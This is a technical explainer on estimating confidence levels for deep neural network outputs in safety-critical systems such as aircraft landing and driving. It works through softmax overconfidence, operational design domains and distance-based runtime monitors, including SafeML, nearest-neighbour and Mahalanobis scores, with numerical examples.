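# Computing confidence levels for neural network outputs in safety-critical embedded systems

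## Why each output of a neural network needs its own confidence level

A deep neural network (DNN) is a function with many layers that maps an input, such as a camera image, to an output, such as a label or the position of an object. Engineers set its numerical parameters by training it on examples, rather than writing rules as they would for ordinary software. They use DNNs in embedded control systems, the computers built into a machine to control it, mostly to interpret sensor data, such as finding pedestrians and road signs for a car or a runway for an aircraft. A DNN produces an output for every input, and a wrong output usually looks like a right one. A confidence level estimates the probability that one particular output is correct. The methods that compute it run alongside the DNN while the machine operates.

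### The network in the control loop

In the simplest loop, a sensor delivers an image, the DNN turns it into a label or a position, a controller computes a command from that result, and an actuator such as a brake or a rudder carries out the command. Real designs have more stages. For example, *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues) outlines a landing system with one visible-light camera and two infrared ones, a unit that merges and shrinks the images, the DNN, and several monitors, which run beside the DNN and accept or reject each of its outputs. This DNN no longer learns in flight, so the same image always gives the same output, which is either right or wrong. The probability in a confidence level therefore reflects missing information about the image, not randomness in the DNN.

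The controller has no correct answer to compare the output with, and often no simpler sensor can supply one. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of emergency braking. A laser measures the distance to an obstacle but cannot distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car must stop, from a moving vehicle, for which slowing slightly is enough. Stopping for every obstacle would make the car close to unusable, so the car has to rely on the DNN to distinguish them, and the laser cannot be used to check whether the DNN is right.

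An error is a wrong output, judged against the correct answer for that input. This is clear enough for a label, but a position needs a tolerance, which can be tight. In the landing images described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026), the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres. Errors also differ in their consequences. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) describes a DNN that encounters an unfamiliar road sign ordering drivers to stop. If the DNN fails to recognise the sign, the car may drive on. If it mistakes the sign for another that also requires stopping, the output is still an error, but the car stops.

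Before deployment, engineers measure a DNN's accuracy, the share of test inputs on which it is correct. A DNN could have 99% accuracy on a test set in which nine images out of ten are clear, with 99.9% of them right, and one in ten is hazy, with 90.9% right. During a flight on a hazy morning, every image is hazy, so the DNN is wrong about once in eleven images rather than the once in a hundred expected from its test accuracy.

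Accuracy also gives every test image the same weight, whatever the consequences of an error. During the approach it is critical not to mistake a highway for a runway, as Forsberg and colleagues point out, while close to the ground it is critical not to miss an obstacle on the runway. More testing cannot fully solve the problem either. An image of 512 by 512 pixels with 24 bits of colour per pixel can take 2 to the power of 6,291,456 different values, a number about 1.9 million digits long. Most of these are meaningless noise, but any test set is still a tiny sample of the images a camera could deliver.

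### What a softmax value is

Many DNNs already produce a number that looks like a confidence level. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds offsets, and usually replaces negative results by zero, an operation known as ReLU. The results are the layer's activations. The last layer of a classifier leaves out the ReLU and yields one number per class, the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z into positive values that sum to one:

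p(class k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

A made-up DNN with three classes has two activations, 2 and 1, in its last hidden layer. Its weights for "runway" are 1.5 and 1, for "highway" 0.5 and 1, and for "taxiway" 0 and 0.5, with no offsets. The runway logit is 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 4.

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Softmax | Softmax if both activations double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
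| Runway | 4.0 | 54.60 | 0.858 | 0.981 |
| Highway | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.116 | 0.018 |
| Taxiway | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.026 | 0.001 |

The output is "runway" with a softmax value of 0.858. Training pushes these values towards probabilities, because the usual training objective rewards a high value for the correct class. But the calculation does not measure how often outputs with a value of 0.858 are correct. In the last column, the pattern of activations is the same and only their size has changed, yet the value rises to 0.981. A photograph of a river would also get three values summing to one, because the DNN has only three classes to choose from.

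The effect of size in the last column holds much more generally. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) starts from the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by an ever larger factor, it eventually stays within one region. There the gap between the largest logit and the others grows in proportion to the factor, and the largest softmax value tends to 1. Under a mild condition, this is true for almost every starting input. The theorem does not apply directly to images because pixel values have an upper limit.

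Their measurements on images still support the same conclusion. One DNN, trained to sort small photographs into ten classes of animals and vehicles, had an accuracy of 0.911 on its test images, but its highest softmax value averaged 0.949. On pictures of house numbers, which fit none of the ten classes, every answer was wrong, yet the average was still 0.80. A threshold on this value that accepted 95% of the DNN's test images would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

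The difference between softmax values and accuracy varies in both size and direction, depending on the DNN and its input data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that newer image classifiers tend to be underconfident on familiar data. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of its test images, with an average gap of 9.4 percentage points between softmax value and accuracy. An older design, the Vision Transformer, had a gap of 3.8 points. On corrupted images, softmax values generally rose relative to accuracy, by an amount that depended on the model. Some DNNs have no softmax value to correct, such as one that outputs only the coordinates of the runway's corners.

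### Three meanings of "confidence"

Much of the literature uses "confidence" for the raw number a monitor or DNN produces, which is more plainly called a "score". *Leveraging Semantic Embeddings for Safety-Critical Applications* (2019) describes a confidence score that rises with the likelihood of a correct classification, so that a threshold can discard the low values. Such a score only has to rank outputs usefully, so it can be any number on any scale, such as a softmax value or a negated distance.

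A confidence level, by contrast, can be tested against observations. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a paper on robot control, states the condition for calibration as P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, where C is the reported confidence and Y is 1 if the robot succeeds. For a DNN, this means that 80% of the outputs with a confidence level of 0.8 should be correct. This condition is not enough, because a monitor that assigned 0.91 to every output of a DNN with 91% accuracy would satisfy it without helping to decide which outputs to reject. To be useful, confidence levels must also differ between correct and incorrect outputs.

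Safety assessors use "confidence" in yet another sense, to mean how strongly the evidence supports a claim about the whole system. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cites work on measuring confidence in assurance cases, the structured arguments engineers submit to show that a system is safe enough. An assessor might be 95% confident that a DNN makes fewer than one error in a thousand images. That 95% describes the assessor's evidence for the error rate, so it is not a confidence level for the DNN's output on any one image.

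### Training, calibration and test data

Developers split their labelled data, which pair each input with its correct answer, into three sets. The training procedure adjusts the DNN's weights to fit the training data. Developers then use separate calibration data to turn scores into confidence levels and to set thresholds. They use the test data only to verify the finished design.

A monitor may compare each new input with stored reference data, and the meaning of a small distance depends on whether those data come from the training set or the test set. If a new image lies close to 50 test images, and the trained DNN labelled 49 of them correctly, those successes are local and approximate evidence that it will label the new image correctly, because the test images had no influence on its weights. The same result on 50 training images would be weaker evidence, because training adjusted the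 weights to produce those labels. A large DNN can reproduce the label of a training image without having learned anything that applies to similar images.

Many distance methods treat closeness to any training image as a sign that the output is reliable, regardless of whether the DNN got that image right. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that the training data often contain images that the trained DNN still gets wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) recommend removing those images before building a monitor, because otherwise it would learn to accept inputs that resemble known errors.

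Developers who use test data as the monitor's reference data need another labelled set to measure independently how well the monitor works. Even when an input is close to the reference data, the DNN's output can be wrong. An attacker can alter a correctly handled image so slightly that people see no difference, and still cause an error.

### Operating conditions, familiar data and model scope

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. People write it down, usually before training begins. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes environment, geography and time of day among these conditions in its guidance on machine learning. The guidance is still under revision, and EASA released the latest version in June 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

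In-distribution data are inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and inputs unlike them are out-of-distribution (OOD). The boundary between the two is blurred. When Guérin and colleagues brightened test images by a factor of two, a DNN's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, and at a factor of four it was 37.9%. The definition does not specify the factor at which the images became OOD.

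The model scope is the set of inputs on which a DNN is correct. Guérin and colleagues write it as all x for which f(x) = Ω(x), where f is the DNN and Ω(x) is the correct answer. (Valentin and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" differently, for inputs in which the DNN has failed to find enough task-relevant features.) Retraining the DNN changes its scope, and mapping its boundary would require knowing the correct answer for every possible input. But a confidence level only estimates the probability that the current input lies within the model scope.

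In runway detection, the three sets can differ widely. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) checked a public set of synthetic landing images against an ODD centred on a cone of permitted approach positions, from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the runway. Only about 64% of the 12,212 training images lay inside the cone. If a DNN had been trained on all of them, images from many positions where it was not meant to work would have resembled its training data, so the researchers removed the images outside the cone before training. The reverse can also happen, when an aircraft is well inside the cone in clear daylight but a faulty camera adds noise that no training image contains.

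The resulting DNN made errors on about 20% of the test images, and the ODD was a poor predictor of which ones. The researchers reported that more than three quarters of the errors occurred inside the cone, and that the DNN was correct on more than three quarters of the images outside it. A monitor that only enforced the ODD would have missed most errors and rejected many correct outputs. Checking for unfamiliar inputs is also an indirect test of correctness, since a DNN can be wrong on familiar images and right on unfamiliar ones.

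### From a score to a decision

Two families of methods are meant to estimate confidence in individual outputs, which the ODD does not provide. Distance methods compare the current input with reference data, either directly or through the features that the DNN computes from it. *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers* (Mandelbaum, 2017) derives a score from the activations of the second-to-last layer, where inputs that the DNN treats alike tend to lie close together. Introspection methods assess an output using the DNN's internal activations. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) trains a small second network to predict from the logits whether the classification is correct. The families overlap because distance methods can also use internal activations.

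The steps after scoring are much the same for every method. Suppose the current image lies at a distance of 3.1 from its nearest reference images, and the DNN was correct on 870 of 1,000 calibration images at about that distance. The confidence level is then 0.87. If the system requires 0.95, the monitor rejects the output and the system switches to a fallback that doesn't need it, such as slowing down or using a simpler controller. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2021) describes a monitor that raises an alarm and also offers an alternative prediction. Many published monitors skip calibration and apply a threshold directly to the score. This is enough to accept or reject an output, but it gives the controller no probability to weigh against the risk of the fallback. That risk can be considerable for an aircraft a few seconds from touchdown, which has fewer good options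 than a car that can usually slow down safely on an empty road.

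## Comparing the input directly with the test data

The simplest monitors use only the input. They need no access to the DNN, so they can reject an image before the DNN processes it. Most of them compare the input with training data, although test data would be a better reference.

### Four numbers for each image

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger et al., 2025) describes a monitor for an air taxi. A DNN searches images from a downward-facing camera for people on the landing pad, and the aircraft must abort the landing if there are any. The flight tests used a small uncrewed aircraft instead of an air taxi, and puppets instead of people. Part of the monitor checks flight conditions against the ODD, such as an altitude of 20 to 50 metres, since people fill fewer pixels when the camera is higher. The rest reduces each image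 to four numbers: its brightness, its saturation (how strong the colours are), its entropy (a measure of disorder, low for a uniform grey image) and its amount of edges.

The team set two kinds of limits on these numbers. Fixed limits remove images that are extremely dark or blurred. The other limits come from the training images, so they are specific to this DNN. If all the training images were taken at midday in summer, the training-based limits would exclude an image taken at dusk that the fixed limits might allow.

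Dario and colleagues reused the four properties in their runway experiment. For each property, such as brightness, they computed its value for every training image and fitted a beta distribution to the results. A beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1, and its density is proportional to x^(a−1) · (1−x)^(b−1), where a and b determine where the curve peaks and how wide it is. They treated values beyond an extreme quantile of the fitted distribution, such as 1%, as out of range. While the system operates, the monitor computes the four properties of each new image and flags the image if any of them is out of range.

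Suppose the fit for brightness gives a = b = 5. Then 1% of the distribution lies below 0.171 and 1% above 0.829, so the monitor flags an image with a brightness of 0.12 and accepts one at 0.3. If all four properties have such limits at both ends, each range excludes about 2% of the training images. The monitor then flags between 2% and 8% of them, depending on how much the four excluded groups overlap.

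The share of images flagged can be much higher for new images. Dario and colleagues tested their monitor on images of 79 runways that were absent from the training data, including some images taken from outside the ODD. The monitor flagged about 19% of the images, and the DNN had been right on most of those. A quantile of the training data is therefore a poor guide to how often the monitor will intervene.

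The method takes little computation, and an engineer can see why it rejected any image. But its four numbers contain almost no information about what the image shows. A highway photographed in the same light as a runway can have the same brightness, saturation, entropy and edge amount. Because the monitor checks each property separately, it also accepts unfamiliar combinations, such as a dark image with many edges, if each value is within range. Dario and colleagues recommend such checks for detecting changes in lighting, weather or the sensor. They write that detecting unfamiliar content requires a method complex enough to interpret the image.

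### What a nearby tested input can prove

A comparison with individual test inputs can support a stronger claim. Suppose the DNN labelled a test image x₀ correctly as class c, and a new image x lies at distance d from it. For each rival class k, the gap between the logits is

g_k(x) = z_c(x) − z_k(x)

The smallest of these gaps at x₀ is the margin m. Assume that each gap changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then

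g_k(x) ≥ g_k(x₀) − L·d ≥ m − L·d

This is positive for every rival if d is less than m/L. Within that radius, no rival can score higher than c, so the DNN must give x the same label as x₀.

That doesn't yet make the label correct, because the correct answer may have changed between the two images. The argument needs a second assumption, that the correct answer Ω stays constant within some radius r of x₀. If d is smaller than both m/L and r, then

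f(x) = f(x₀) = Ω(x₀) = Ω(x)

and the new output is correct.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A DNN examines greyscale images of 512 by 512 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, and labels the runway "clear" or "obstructed". Distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. On a test image of a clear runway, the logits are 5.2 for "clear" and 2.2 for "obstructed", a margin of 3. If L is 0.25, the label cannot change within a distance of 3 / 0.25 = 12. A new image at distance 8 from the test image has a margin of at least 3 − 0.25 × 8 = 1, so the DNN will certainly label it "clear".

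Suppose an obstacle appears on the runway. It covers 10 by 10 pixels and darkens each by 0.5, which moves the image by √(100 × 0.25) = 5. Since 5 is less than 12, the bound guarantees that the DNN still outputs "clear", which is now wrong. The correct answer stays the same only within some radius below 5, perhaps 4, so the argument supports outputs only up to that distance.

L is also hard to establish. Engineers can estimate it by comparing many pairs of images, but they may miss the pair with the steepest change. Provable bounds on L for a large DNN are often so loose that the radius is close to zero. A single successful attack also limits the radius that engineers can claim. If an attacker can flip the answer for this test image by moving it a distance of 0.5, then L is at least 3 / 0.5 = 6, and the radius shrinks from 12 to at most 0.5.

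### Why pixel distance works badly for images

The obstacle in the example is a small change by this measure. Harmless changes can be much larger:

| Change to the image | Pixels affected | Change per pixel | Distance | Does the correct answer change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A small obstacle appears | 100 | 0.5 | 5.0 | Yes |
| The whole image becomes slightly brighter | 262,144 | 0.02 | 10.2 | No |
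| The camera view shifts sideways by one pixel | 10,240 | 0.5 | 50.6 | No |

The last row assumes that the image contains 20 full-height vertical edges, each with a contrast of 0.5. A one-pixel shift changes 512 pixels along each edge. A person could not tell the shifted image from the original, but it is ten times as far from the original as the image with the obstacle. No threshold on this distance can accept the shifted image and reject the obstructed runway.

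High dimensionality also makes distances less useful for telling images apart. For images of this size with independent random pixels, the distance between two images averages about 209, with a standard deviation of only 0.24, so the nearest image is hardly nearer than the farthest. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are similar, which weakens the effect, but having a reference image close to every new input still requires an enormous number of them.

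Another approach is to check whether a new image lies among the training images, rather than close to one of them. This can be defined as lying inside their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training images. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, found that test images practically never lie inside the hull. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of the others unless there are more than about 2^(d/2) / d of them. For 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion points, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

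The theorem doesn't cover photographs, so the team also tested three standard image collections. They kept between 1 and 147 values from each image. The share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as they kept more values, and was negligible long before they reached full images. A monitor that rejected everything outside the hull would reject nearly every input, including those the DNN gets right. The team concludes that being outside the hull does not indicate poor performance.

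How far an input lies outside the convex hull of the training set may still matter. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that real test images are much closer to the hull of their training set than images with randomly shuffled pixels are to the hull of theirs. Distance in pixels can also differ sharply from distance in the features a DNN computes. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports pairs of images that are close in pixels but far apart in features, and other pairs that are close in features but far apart in pixels. This is one reason why many methods compare activations instead.

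### Searching stored inputs while the system runs

*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger et al., 2025) presents monitors that store each past input with the DNN's output. After the DNN labels each new input, the monitor finds all stored inputs within a fixed radius ε of it and raises an alarm if any of them received a different label. It also returns the conflicting inputs so that a person can examine them.

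These monitors store unlabelled past inputs. If the correct answer really is constant within ε, an alarm proves that the DNN was wrong on at least one of the two inputs, but not which. The absence of an alarm proves much less, because the DNN may have made the same error on both inputs, or there may have been no stored input nearby. The authors also show that a run without alarms does not establish that the DNN is robust on future inputs. Engineers could run the same search over a fixed set of labelled test images, which would match the argument about tested inputs more closely and keep the memory from growing.

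For pixel comparisons, the team measured distance as the largest change in any one pixel and set ε to 8/255 (about 0.03) for the smaller images. By this measure, the slightly brighter image in the table above is close to the original, at 0.02, and the image with the obstacle is far away, at 0.5. This is an improvement on Euclidean distance, but the one-pixel shift is also at 0.5. For content comparisons, the team used DINOv2, a separate neural network that converts an image into 384 numbers, and measured the Euclidean distance between these sets of numbers.

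The times below are for comparing the new input with every stored input. CIFAR-10 contains very small photographs, CIFAR-10-C contains corrupted versions of them, and ImageNet contains larger photographs.

| Images compared | Inputs in the sequence | Numbers per input | Time per input | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 20,000 | 3,072 | 3.7 ms | 2.2 GB |
| ImageNet, pixels | 10,000 | 150,528 | 260 ms | 64 GB |
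| CIFAR-10-C, DINOv2 | 20,000 | 384 | 2.4 ms | 0.39 GB |
| ImageNet, DINOv2 | 10,000 | 384 | 33 ms | 0.38 GB |

A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers an image every 33 milliseconds, so the pixel search on ImageNet would fall behind. A tree-shaped index, which is meant to avoid comparing the input with every test image, made the search slower. It took 7.7 seconds per image, or 0.62 seconds when spread over 16 threads. Such indexes help most when there are very many inputs with few dimensions each.

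The monitors distinguished between better and worse DNNs. On the CIFAR-10 sequence, which included deliberately attacked images, a DNN trained to resist attacks caused about a fifth as many alarms as an ordinary one. In the DINOv2 experiments, though, the alarm rate mostly fell as the corruption worsened. Gupta and colleagues suspect that heavily corrupted images were no longer close enough to their originals to count as neighbours. A monitor of this kind can therefore raise fewer alarms as conditions get worse, unless it also treats a lack of neighbours as a warning.

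Another method avoids the search by training an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − D(E(x))‖², where E compresses and D rebuilds. Developers train both parts on the DNN's training images, expecting unfamiliar images to be rebuilt less accurately. But the score still adds up squared pixel differences, so a slight error across the whole image can outweigh a missing obstacle. Failing to rebuild the small obstacle from the earlier example raises the error by 100 × 0.25 = 25, while blurring a harmless texture by 0.02 in every pixel raises it by 105. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues also object in *Keep your Distance* that an autoencoder is itself an opaque neural network, which makes it hard to give guarantees about the monitor.

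### Comparing a window of inputs

*SafeML* (2020) introduced a method, also called SafeML, that compares the distribution of recent inputs with that of the training data and works with any type of classifier. During development, engineers store the distribution of each feature for each class in the training data. A feature can be any number that describes the input, such as its brightness. During operation, a monitor collects inputs in a buffer and sorts them by predicted class, since the correct classes are unknown. It then measures how far each feature's distribution has moved from the stored one.

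It describes each distribution by its empirical distribution function, F(t), the share of sample values that are at most t. For example, four training images might have brightness values of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and a window of four new images might have values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8.

| Brightness t | Training images, F(t) | Window, G(t) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
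| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest difference between the two functions, here 0.5. The Wasserstein distance is the area between them. Each difference applies over a step of 0.1, so the area is 0.1 × (0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.2, which is how much brighter the new images are. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance reaches its maximum of 1 once the two samples no longer overlap, while the Wasserstein distance continues to grow as they move further apart.

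If the window instead contains 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.0, three images are ordinary and the fourth is completely white. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance drops to 0.25 and the Wasserstein distance to 0.1, both half their values for the uniformly brighter window. A single input in a window of n can change the empirical distribution function by at most 1/n, or 0.008 for a window of 120. SafeML rates the window as a whole, so every output in it gets the same rating, and SafeML alone cannot identify which one is wrong.

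The method can estimate accuracy over the window, but the first experiments had mixed results. One test used an artificial pattern with two features and two classes. For four of the five classifiers, the estimate based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance was between 0.928 and 0.931, while their lowest true accuracies ranged from 0.975 to 0.996. The fifth classifier could draw only a straight boundary, which cannot separate this pattern. Its lowest true accuracy was 0.508, hardly better than guessing, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov estimate was 0.772, and an estimate based on another distance measure was 0.986. Because the method measures how much the data have changed, it can give a high estimate to a classifier that performs badly even on data like its training data.

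In *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues extended SafeML to images of German traffic signs. They shrank each image to 30 by 30 pixels and compared the distributions pixel by pixel in each colour, using a buffer of 15 images. They also added a bootstrap test, which draws 1,000 random resamples to estimate how often a distance as large as the observed one would arise by chance. The monitor ignores any distance whose probability is 0.05 or more. They compared the estimated accuracy with the true accuracy for five kinds of sign that matter for safety, and the Wasserstein distance gave the best estimate for three. The method works only if the pixels line up, and they warn that a buffer may miss a sudden change.

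In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist tested more realistic driving images. They cut out vehicles, pedestrians and other objects from street scenes and trained a DNN to sort them into 23 classes. Accuracy varied from 76% to 98% by class, and they report that it correlated with the distance between training and test images. Road barriers, whose images varied greatly, had the lowest accuracy and a notably large distance. However, they compared only whole classes, and did so retrospectively. The computation was too slow for a moving car even on a powerful workstation, and they had no threshold for deciding when a distance was too large.

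### Choosing the window and the threshold

A short window gives noisy distances and a long one delays the warning. Farhad and colleagues chose the length by power analysis, which calculates how many samples a statistical test needs to detect a difference of a given size. In the textbook case of comparing two averages, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detection, each sample needs about

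n ≈ 15.7 / δ²

values, where δ is the difference divided by the standard deviation. A difference of half a standard deviation needs 63 images, about two seconds of video at 30 frames per second. Half that difference needs 251 images, or more than eight seconds.

Their own test used a driving simulator and a classifier that distinguished safe, moderate and dangerous driving styles. They calculated from a power analysis that they needed 91 samples, then added a margin of 30% and used 120. This is four seconds of data, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 56 metres. The formula assumes independent samples, but consecutive video frames are correlated, so 120 frames contain less information than 120 separate scenes.

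To set the threshold, they measured the distance between a sample of the training data and the test inputs that the classifier got wrong. They started from that value and raised it in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation while counting correct and false alarms. With the classifier they used, the average Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance was 0.083 for misclassified inputs and 0.019 for the others. They found a usable threshold for most distance measures with the moderate driving style. The balance between correct and false alarms was much worse for the dangerous style, where a warning would matter most.

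The scoring made the task easier than it would be on the road. A window counted as wrong only if all 120 outputs were errors, and as right if at least 80% were correct. Most real windows with a problem would fall between the two. The same team's test on traffic signs separated errors from correct outputs completely, but most of the errors came from a type of sign that they had deliberately left out of training. They also measured distance in the DNN's last layer instead of in pixels.

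*Q-SafeML* (2025) lists later versions of SafeML for time series, for models that predict numbers instead of classes, and for a DNN's internal layers. The paper still describes choosing the threshold as a challenge, although SafeML is one of the few techniques that the German specification DIN SPEC 92005 cites.

### Feeding the result into a risk model

A distance alone doesn't determine what a vehicle should do, so *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) passes SafeML's result to a Bayesian network, a graph of variables linked by conditional probabilities. In the paper's simulation, vehicles follow a leader in a platoon and use a DNN to read speed limits. The Bayesian network combines the sign, SafeML's result, the vehicle's speed, the gap to the vehicle in front and the quality of the sensors. It gives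 probabilities for six states, from fully safe to a critical failure of the DNN. If the DNN fails critically, the vehicle falls back to a simpler form of cruise control.

With a safe gap and a speed below the limit on the sign, the probability of the critical state was about 4% without a SafeML flag and 54% with one. The flag can therefore trigger the fallback even when every other reading looks normal. But the Bayesian network receives only a yes or a no, so the probability was 54.08% in each of six flagged cases, however far the image was from the training data.

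This version of SafeML can assess a single image by treating its pixels as the window. For each of red, green and blue, it compares the pixel values with those of all training images of the predicted class and computes a bootstrap probability. It flags the image if the smallest of the three probabilities is 0.01 or less. In the ten cases the paper lists, SafeML flagged all six errors but also two of the four correct outputs. The authors consider such false alarms acceptable because the fallback is not disruptive. Ten selected cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

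This design is also likely to raise many false alarms. Training images of one sign range from dark to bright, so their pooled pixel values are widely spread, while a single photograph usually covers a narrower range. An ordinary image can therefore differ significantly from the pool. The comparison also ignores where each pixel is, so shuffling a traffic sign's pixels into noise would leave its score unchanged.

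## Measuring distance in the network's learned features

To avoid the problems of pixel distance, most distance methods compare the DNN's internal activations, usually those of the second-to-last layer, which are called features. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, reduces the 150,528 numbers in a colour photograph to 2,048 features.

### Why a late layer groups similar inputs

Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, so the last layer can only separate classes with flat boundaries. The earlier layers have to compute features that such boundaries can separate by class. Training therefore pushes these layers to give images of a runway at noon and at dusk similar features, although nearly every pixel differs.

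How well the classes cluster varies from one DNN to another. *ReMaD* (2026) lists clustering by class as an assumption behind distance methods, and engineers can test it. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*, used the silhouette value

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is an input's average distance to the rest of its own class and b its average distance to the nearest other class. The value is negative if the input is closer to another class. On images of German traffic signs in 43 classes, the average was −0.23 for raw pixels and 0.24 for the features of an ordinary classifier.

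### Distance to the nearest stored examples

The score that Mandelbaum and Weinshall derive from the features uses the k training images nearest to the new input. If d_j is the distance to neighbour j, y_j is that neighbour's label and ŷ is the DNN's output, the score is

D(x) = Σ_{j: y_j = ŷ} exp(−d_j) / Σ_j exp(−d_j)

Suppose the DNN's output is "runway" and the four nearest training images lie at distances of 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0. The third is a highway and the others are runways. The weights exp(−d) are 0.368, 0.301, 0.223 and 0.135, so the score is 0.804 / 1.027 = 0.78. If all four distances grow by 5, every weight shrinks by the same factor and the score is still 0.78. The score measures how strongly the neighbours agree with the output, and can be high even when they are all far from the input.

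Mandelbaum and Weinshall tested whether the score separates correct outputs from errors. They used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen error. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The alternative in the table is the entropy of the softmax values, −Σ p_k log p_k, which measures how evenly those values are spread and needs no stored data.

| Images | Ordinary training: entropy | Ordinary training: distance | Training with a distance term: entropy | Training with a distance term: distance |
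| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 0.833 | 0.789 | 0.837 | 0.853 |
| STL-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.806 | 0.798 | 0.786 | 0.824 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.907 | 0.925 |

With ordinary training, the distance score did not beat entropy on any of the three. It did beat entropy when the training objective included a term that pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. An engineer who cannot retrain the DNN has little reason to expect a gain from this score.

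Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, drop the labels and use only the distance:

1. Divide the feature vector of each training image by its length, z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖, and store the result.
2. Do the same for the new image to get z*.
3. Find r_k, the distance from z* to its k-th nearest stored vector.
4. Reject the image if r_k exceeds a threshold, typically one that accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

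The division removes the effect of size, so activations of (2, 1) and (4, 2) become the same point. Sun and colleagues found this step essential because familiar images tended to have longer feature vectors, so even two familiar images could lie far apart. With normalisation, the share of OOD images accepted fell by 61 percentage points.

Because this measure does not use the labels, an image surrounded closely by 25 runways and 25 highways gets a good score, even though the DNN could easily have confused the two.

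### Distance to class means

Storing an average for each class takes far less memory than storing examples. The usual method comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class in the training data, and one covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around their class means. The score of a new input is

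M(x) = −min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. A deviation increases this distance more in directions where the features usually vary little.

If a class has mean (0, 0) and two independent features with variances 4 and 0.25, the point (3, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of √(3² / 4) = 1.5, and the point (0, 1.5) has a distance of √(1.5² / 0.25) = 3. The first point is twice as far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but the second is more unusual because the second feature rarely varies that much.

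The example uses the class's own covariance, whereas Lee and colleagues use a single matrix for all classes. Suppose a second class of equal size has variances of 0.25 and 4. Averaging the two classes' variances gives a shared variance of 2.125 in both directions. The distances from the first class mean become 2.06 for (3, 0) and 1.03 for (0, 1.5), so the more unusual point now looks closer.

Lee and colleagues justify the shared matrix by showing that if the features of each class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. They conclude that the features of a softmax classifier might be normally distributed. But the converse does not hold, since other distributions lead to the same form. Sun and colleagues tested the features of their DNN for normality, and every class failed.

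The score also uses the distance to the nearest class mean, regardless of which class the DNN predicts. An image that the DNN labels "highway" can get a good score because it lies close to the mean for "runway". Measuring the distance to the mean of the predicted class would expose this disagreement.

### Distance between softmax values

The cheapest variant needs only the softmax values. Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, average the softmax vectors of all correctly classified training images in each class. They call this average the class centroid, and measure the Euclidean distance from it:

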